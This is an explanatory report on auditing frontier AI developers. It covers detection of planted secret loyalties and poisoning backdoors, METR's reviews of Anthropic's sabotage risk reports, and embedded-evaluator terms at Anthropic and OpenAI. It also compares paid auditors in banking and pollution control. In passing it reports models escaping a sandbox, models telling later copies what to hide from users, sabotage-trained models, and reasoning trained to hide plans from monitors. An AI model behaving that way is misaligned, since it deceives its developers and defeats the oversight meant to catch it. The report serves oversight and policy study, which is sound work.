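The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, giving the auditor progressively more information. Detection was 0% when she knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and still 0% when she also knew what kind of conversation would trigger it but not which politician it favoured. Some techniques worked only after she learned the politician's name, and the best, asking directly, succeeded at most 17% of the time.

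But when another AI model read random samples of 100 training conversations, it could pick out the poisoned ones, even in a set where they made up only about 3%. Its ratings became less precise as the poisoned share fell. If one conversation in 32 is poisoned, a sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one, since 1 − (31/32)^100 is about 0.96. Real training sets are far larger, and an attacker may need to poison very few documents. Earlier work that Lamerton and Roger cite found that about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a model with up to 13 billion parameters (weights). An inspector who sampled 100 documents from a set of many millions would almost certainly miss them, so she would need some idea of what to search for.

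All these results come from deliberately planted faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that help find these may not help find natural ones. Natural faults may be harder to find, because planting a behaviour with a small amount of extra training tends to leave clear traces inside the model, which natural faults may lack. They may also be easier to find, because a red team deliberately hides its work and a natural fault may not be hidden. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that, in an in-house audit at Anthropic, a human working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company without hiding it, and did not accuse either of two benign models.

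### What documents and interviews add

Some important facts about a model aren't in the model. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe, and asked METR to review the argument. From 20 August, METR's staff could read an unredacted draft and question Anthropic's employees on a shared Slack channel.

They also received a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sample data from earlier safety tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. Early in the review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that the developer hadn't penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought,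 because such training can teach a model to hide its plans rather than abandon them. METR also asked Anthropic to make its answers available to employees, so that anyone who knew better could object.

The checklist led to the discovery of an error. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who studied only the model's reasoning would have struggled to discover this, because reasoning that training has made look innocent can read the same as reasoning that is innocent. The case is more useful as an example because there is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, which suggests that a company can be wrong about its own training even when it answers in good faith.

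The interviews produced less. METR wanted to speak to employees who hadn't seen the official answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but this is weak evidence because one volunteer can't know about everything on the checklist. After reading the checklist answers, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models.

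METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with some of the reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to reason in writing about a bad goal if training had made the behaviour instinctive. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness hadn't distorted its tests. A draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The version published in October 2025 listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response to the draft.

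The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR again accepted the main conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible, but was more critical of the evidence. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't hide bad goals from the company's tests, because METR knew of misbehaviour those tests had missed. METR also said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

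METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of them had originally said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. A private conversation with those five might have shown whether it had, but METR describes only written exchanges with Anthropic.

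METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and not all of the answers strengthened the company's case. One test measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the report said. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Someone who had read only the published report would have had no reason to change their mind about either.

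Anthropic also asked METR to judge what the company had removed from the first report. The cuts covered how Anthropic filters data and trains its models, how its models differ, and the state of its internal research. METR compared the two versions and found the cuts small, clearly marked and justified on balance. METR's own conclusion partly depended on some removed material about how much more capable Opus 4 might be than its predecessor, so it asked Anthropic to add a summary of that material, and Anthropic did.

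The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. METR thought that publishing the redacted text would disadvantage Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although it would have released part of one passage. METR also corrected the reasons given for two redactions. Anthropic had labeled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and had given public safety as the reason for another that also concerned the company's own security.

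This is a sensible use of an outsider, because the public can't judge a deletion without seeing the deleted text. But Anthropic could also have vetoed the second review, a power that METR said it wanted to remove from future arrangements. METR reported that the only change it made because of Anthropic's check was to reword one minor point. Four companies gave METR access for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The embedded evaluators' contracts set new terms again that autumn.

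METR approved the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, but it did not review whether the report should have included various things that Anthropic had told it in private correspondence. A review of redactions does not cover facts that a company left out of its first draft.

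## What access did AI companies give embedded evaluators in 2026?

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports using the documents and answers Anthropic sent it. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices and systems, so she may also come across information the developer did not send. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to let outsiders work this way, with roughly the access of an employee. By late November, Anthropic had given such access to one organisation, METR. OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms.

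### What the companies wanted to control

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's older contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI's confidential information included the contract terms, unreleased models' answers, and testers' own work based on those answers. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but a company that has to approve a report as accurate can also delay a report it merely disagrees with.

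From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI tried a closer arrangement with METR and Redwood Research, which found weaknesses in its internal monitoring. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, CNA reported. The two researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose those redactions on their own, so readers of the summary can't tell what is missing. Both said they expected more transparency in future.

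Anthropic and OpenAI each sought significant control over what embedded reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to an October Reuters report cited in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This conflict is hard to avoid because a company's training secrets may also be the best evidence of whether training taught a model to deceive. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

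OpenAI had set out its own position on 22 September, listing four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle would give OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors published them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding about how managers behaved, which a software patch can't fix.

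### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic was the first to announce embedded evaluators, on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. It said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test its models and their safeguards. The evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's". They could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. ITPro reported that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

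But Anthropic also said that many details were still being worked out, and the announcements left out most of what a reader would need to judge the arrangement. Accenture promised "a dedicated team" without saying how large. The headline figure is vague too. Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, whereas Accenture's press release describes the same money as going into AI safety, which could cover a great deal besides inspecting Anthropic. (Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and the two firms already had a partnership to sell AI services, as NDTV Profit notes.)

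The agreement with METR is much more specific. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees now have the laptops, office space and permissions that Amodei pledged in September. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

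METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only within narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the removed text. NDTV reports that METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture as things that Anthropic may redact. If METR can see this information but not publish it, it can still take it into account in its assessments.

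Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. An evaluator in the lowest tier carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Since METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, Accenture can't be in it, although a month earlier Anthropic had described Accenture's access in almost the same words it now used for METR's.

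| Term | Accenture (Faculty) | METR | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | Unclear | Six | Unclear |
| Duration | Unclear, though the investment plan runs for five years | Unclear | One review of a chapter |
| Systems and records open | An employee's access promised in September, less than METR's in October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff can open | What the narrow review needs |
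| Contact with employees | Direct, according to the September announcement | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR | Unclear |
| Who sets the questions | Unclear | METR | A narrow scope fixed in advance |
| Who may publish | Unclear | METR, without approval | SecureBio, with approval |
| What Anthropic may redact | Unclear | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Anthropic approves the whole text |
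| May the evaluator disclose redactions? | Unclear | Yes, and she may dispute them | Unclear |

An evaluator in the lowest tier has publication rights much like those of OpenAI's testers in 2025. There is a case for starting there, since a developer may want to see how an organisation handles less sensitive information before sharing more. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. But this means SecureBio has to write a possibly critical review for a company that will soon decide whether to expand its access and publication rights.

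### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor's access depends on what the evaluation needs. According to the post, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four can between them use model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and can discuss the work with the people responsible for it. The table compares the four agreements with the summer pilot.

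| Term | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | One from each | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | Three weeks | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks |
| Systems and records open | Internal code and documentation | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring alerts | Internal activity of models, including during training | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
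| Contact with employees | Some technical staff | People OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who sets the questions | Limited to OpenAI's monitoring | Four agreed claims | Mainly OpenAI's needs | METR, within that run | An agreed review of OpenAI's own tests |
| Who may publish | Both, but only a broad summary | Apollo, in two reports | Goodfire, as the work goes on | METR | Transluce, except on internal-only models |
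| What OpenAI may redact | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May the evaluator disclose redactions? | No | Yes, with their effect on the conclusions | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if they affected the conclusions |

Goodfire fits the description of an independent evaluator least well. The company studies what happens inside models, and its staff will watch training runs, find faults and help correct them. OpenAI names its own researchers as the main audience for the results. Mowshowitz is right that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The work may well make models safer, but it shouldn't count as a check on whether OpenAI is telling the truth.

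METR has the most freedom to choose its questions. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It can also sample checkpoints, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second test of OpenAI's monitoring.

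Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaining a high score without doing the task properly). They can bring some of their own tools and read the raw chain of thought of a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI vets the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which should make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing for OpenAI.

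The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. If OpenAI's tests caught deception in every released model but missed it in the newest internal one, the public report could describe only the successes. The restriction continues OpenAI's 2025 rule about unreleased models, and it covers the models that did the damage in the summer of 2026. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, so somebody above the chief executive will know about such a problem even if the public doesn't. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to that committee.

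### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Their subject is subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. They will test four claims, in two stages:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use.
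4. If a model did plan subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim calls for different evidence. To test whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs to see what models did in training and what rewards they received. OpenAI will supply the relevant code and datasets, along with reinforcement learning results, including rewards and any available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Results on the claim about evaluations are weaker because models can recognize that they are being tested. Records of internal use help because they show models doing real work. However, finding no subversion in those records proves little unless OpenAI would have noticed it if it had occurred, so the result on internal use can be no stronger than the result on detection.

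The claim about internal use also depends on which use Apollo examines. OpenAI has already described a model that escaped its sandbox during an internal exercise, and others that told later copies what to hide from users. On a broad definition of subversion, these incidents already make the claim false for OpenAI's models as a whole. But UA.News reports that the assessment will cover only agreed models and periods. If Apollo finds nothing, readers will need to know who chose the periods and whether Apollo could have asked for others.

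OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and will include questions it couldn't assess. Similar rules apply to redactions. OpenAI may remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects a reader's ability to judge that conclusion.

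Apollo's contact with employees is more restricted. OpenAI selects the people Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* explains that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This rule may do little harm when an engineer wants to clarify a chart, but it would probably stop an employee from reporting that her manager hid a failed test, particularly so soon after the dismissals at OpenAI.

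Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in a permitted conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two days, Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If the logs are inconclusive, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers may never hear about the monitor.

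The rule is defensible because engineers misremember things, and a remark over lunch isn't a company's considered position. A formal statement is also more useful, since a regulator or court can hold the company to it. But OpenAI can confirm whatever helps it and decline to confirm the rest. Apollo's right to disclose refusals makes this less attractive, because a long list of them would look bad. Still, the rule works better for facts that leave records than for warnings and doubts that people express only in conversation.

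### Is this the access that Altman promised?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November agreements were very narrow in scope and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She thinks staff are valuable to an evaluator because they "help you find your blind spots". Slack messages are valuable in a similar way because employees didn't write them for an inspector.

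Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, instead of being hired for a specific job. Korbak is in dispute with OpenAI. Mother Jones also criticised the agreements, and disclosed that its parent organisation has sued the company. But Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees with them about the facts. It wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and it had no obvious reason to play down its own agreement.

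Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has fallen short, but he was pleased that it had voluntarily let in credible organisations that would do useful work. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, which went considerably further. He hoped the pilots would lead OpenAI to fulfil the whole pledge.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokeswoman told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose for their importance in testing key safety claims.

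OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of the agreements as audits with a fixed scope, since an assessor who wants to know whether training rewarded deception doesn't need to see everything an employee sees. But employee-like access is useful because an evaluator can notice problems nobody planned to look for, and the reply doesn't address this. The lack of standards can't explain the shortfall in access, because Anthropic also had none to follow when it reached its agreement with METR a month earlier.

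Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Anthropic is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, but by late November none appears to have announced an embedded evaluator. The Accord may not require one, because a company could satisfy it by hiring an outside auditor that never works in its offices.

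### How much can a company redact?

METR's embedded team at Anthropic does not seem to have published an assessment by late November either. But on 5 November METR published the results of another investigation at Anthropic, conducted under older terms. It is the best available example of the effect a redaction right can have. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

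METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that employees who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help. Still, an outsider with access only to the public models could not have collected it.

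In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This was awkward for Anthropic because the review was published in the month the company planned to go public.

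According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that describing exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

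His safety argument is hard to dismiss, because anyone worried that AI research is accelerating should hesitate to publish instructions for accelerating it. But METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert would be most useful in such cases, and no other outside expert can now examine that evidence, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement on the central question. They at least know about this limit, because METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

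The October agreement should make it harder for Anthropic to remove so much, because each deletion would have to fit one of the listed categories and METR could publicly object. Anthropic could still remove a lot if it reads "model architecture" broadly, since that phrase could cover almost anything about how a company builds its models.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) assign teams of examiners to the largest banks. Many examiners have worked in the bank's offices year-round. They read internal reports, attend meetings with managers, and review particular businesses in detail. They also rate the bank on matters such as capital and management. If they find a weakness, they can require the bank to correct it, and their agency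 can fine the bank, restrict its business, or remove its officers.

Bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records. The bank doesn't select the agency that examines it, approve a list of questions or end the arrangement when a contract runs out. METR has no such powers, and Anthropic chose it. Examiners can also force a bank to make changes, which METR can't do at Anthropic. But METR can tell the public what it thinks, whereas examiners' reports are secret, and a bank that published its own report could break the law. The public may therefore never hear about the changes examiners force.

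Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to the comparison because of the team's size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure. He is right that six people will have to leave a lot unread, but larger teams haven't always helped. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. The bank had some 260,000 employees, so even 65 examiners were spread thinly. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had stopped sending the OCC some of the relevant performance reports, and that the examiners hadn't followed up. The examiners had a legal right to this information but didn't notice it was missing.

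Examiners can also see a problem and fail to pursue it. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Staff told Beim and his small team that examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised, relied on them for information and wanted to stay on good terms with the people who supplied it. One interviewee had seen colleagues begin to adopt the bank's point of view within weeks of arriving. Beim's report called this regulatory capture.

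Beim also found that New York Fed staff were reluctant to disagree with their managers, and often waited to hear what a superior thought before giving an opinion. Decisions needed so much consensus that strong criticisms became weaker as they moved up the organisation. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them when they did.

The New York Fed reorganised its supervision, but the problem may have persisted. Carmen Segarra, whom it hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after about seven months, citing poor performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit. In 2014 journalists published extracts from recordings she had secretly made of her colleagues, some of whom sounded very anxious not to offend the bank.

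METR's six employees face much the same pressures with less protection. They will share an office with Anthropic's staff for months, depend on their help to find things, and have no legal recourse if the company stops cooperating. But METR publishes its work, so outsiders can see when a criticism looks too gentle. Its November assessment also disclosed that team members disagreed about some of the results, whereas Beim's interviewees had learned to keep such disagreements to themselves.

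## Who pays the inspectors, and does it change what they report?

An AI evaluator who annoys a developer may lose a contract or the access her work depends on, while a bank examiner can annoy a bank without losing her salary. There is little direct evidence of how much this changes what AI evaluators write. But in a large experiment in India, pollution auditors filed far fewer false results once the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them.

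### The price of an honest report

Suppose an inspector has found a serious problem and is deciding whether to report it or to write something kinder. Call the chance that an unfavourable report costs her the client q, and the value of the future work she would lose V. Call the chance that somebody exposes a false favourable report p, and her loss if that happens D. On average, honesty costs her qV and dishonesty costs her pD, so she loses money by being honest if

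qV > pD

If future work is worth $10 million to an evaluator and an unfavourable report has a 50% chance of ending it, honesty costs the evaluator $5 million on average. If there is a 10% chance that anyone exposes a false report, the loss from exposure has to exceed $50 million before honesty is the more profitable choice, and a small evaluator may not have that much to lose. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the values for a real evaluator, but they give an idea of how large the penalty for a false report may need to be.

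The formula leaves out that many inspectors would refuse to lie at any price. But an inspector can usually please a client without lying, by choosing a softer adjective or not asking about something. Nobody is likely to notice a question she never asked, so for this kind of leniency p is close to zero and even a ruinous D makes little difference. Redactions also lower p. When Anthropic removed the most informative evidence from METR's November assessment, it made any mistake by METR harder to catch.

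METR takes no fees from developers, but an evaluator without access to unreleased models has much less to publish, and its reputation and donations depend on what it publishes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She didn't name them, and their worry doesn't prove that anyone has changed a report. Still, access works much like a fee, except that it doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. A developer can grant more of it after a favorable report and less after a harsh one.

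METR's *Updates* lists seven tests or reviews of Anthropic's models and practices between October 2025 and November 2026, and three of OpenAI's. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would lose a large part of its work. OpenAI has praised "sustained relationships built on trusted access" between developers and testers. These relationships help an evaluator learn how a company works, but they also increase V.

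### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of whether payment changes reports took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its highly polluting factories have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. As safeguards, the rules had the regulator recertify audit teams every two years, let it ban auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

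Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
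- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the colleges.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The gap was most striking for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, where auditors put only 7% of readings above the limit, but the colleges found 59% above it when they checked. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, which made a factory look legal without making its readings suspiciously low.

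Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the experiment.

The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between factories). For one common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. The dirtiest factories seem to have made most of the cuts, probably because they faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between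 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Each reform changes a term of the formula:

| Reform | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Lowers q | A factory can't replace an auditor who reports a violation |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Lowers V | The factory no longer controls the auditor's income |
| Repeat measurements | Raises p | The colleges may catch a false reading |
| Pay for accuracy | Raises D | The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500 |

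The flat fee probably raised D as well, because an auditor loses more from a ban when the work pays better. In the invented example above, raising p from 10% to 20% would cut the necessary penalty from $50 million to $25 million.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, but no control group received the other reforms without it. Auditors whose readings the colleges had recently checked at factories outside the new system also became more accurate there, which suggests that the checks had an effect of their own. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depends on the others. If a central fund pays the auditor but the factory still chooses which one to use, the factory will look for a lenient one. Repeat measurements are also a weak deterrent while a reputation for leniency brings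 auditors work.

The researchers warn that the results of the Gujarat experiment may not carry over to other sectors, and AI differs in important ways. A college could return to the same chimney ten days later to check an auditor's reading, but a second AI evaluator needs the same model and the same level of access, which few developers would grant twice. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year and a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. An accurate report on an AI company may improve its behaviour much less if nobody with similar powers reads it.

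### Enron and the rating agencies

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use the energy company Enron as a warning in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it, including consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid the company's debts. Enron collapsed in 2001, and within a year Andersen had almost disappeared too. The risk of losing nearly all its business had not been enough to protect investors. One reason may be that the partners who dealt with Enron gained directly from its fees, while tens of thousands of colleagues shared the eventual loss.

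In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a new overseer for the auditors of listed companies and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. It also gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of the client's board instead of its managers, though the client still pays. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

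Credit rating agencies had much the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds paid for the ratings and could shop around for a good one. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake, as the formula predicts for a larger V.

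In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the rating agencies to charge upfront, so that a seller would have to pay even for a rating it disliked. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to some securities, a little like Gujarat's random assignment, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only ordered a study of the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

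### Who could pay for AI evaluations?

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said the work was too important and urgent to wait, but that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Direct payment is quick, and a rich developer can afford a large team. But Anthropic decides whether to renew the contract, so it controls both q and V. Fathom's Andrew Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom has a stake in this argument because it campaigns for government-licensed verifiers, but the evidence from Gujarat supports his claim.

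METR is funded by donations. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Some of the new money may have to last several years. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

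A developer can't stop these donations, but donors can lose interest. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support a whole field. It may also push evaluators in the opposite direction, because if an evaluator's donors worry about AI, an alarming report may help it raise more money than a reassuring one would.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in July 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, so five companies might raise $50 million to $250 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, could provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. The fund would choose the evaluators as well as pay them. If developers still chose their own evaluators, the evaluators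 would have to please them to get the next job.

The plan's weakness is that joining is voluntary. A company that disliked a report could reduce its contribution, and one that never joined would save money. A compulsory levy would solve this. Sarbanes-Oxley set a precedent by requiring listed companies and brokers to pay annual fees to support the overseer it created. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

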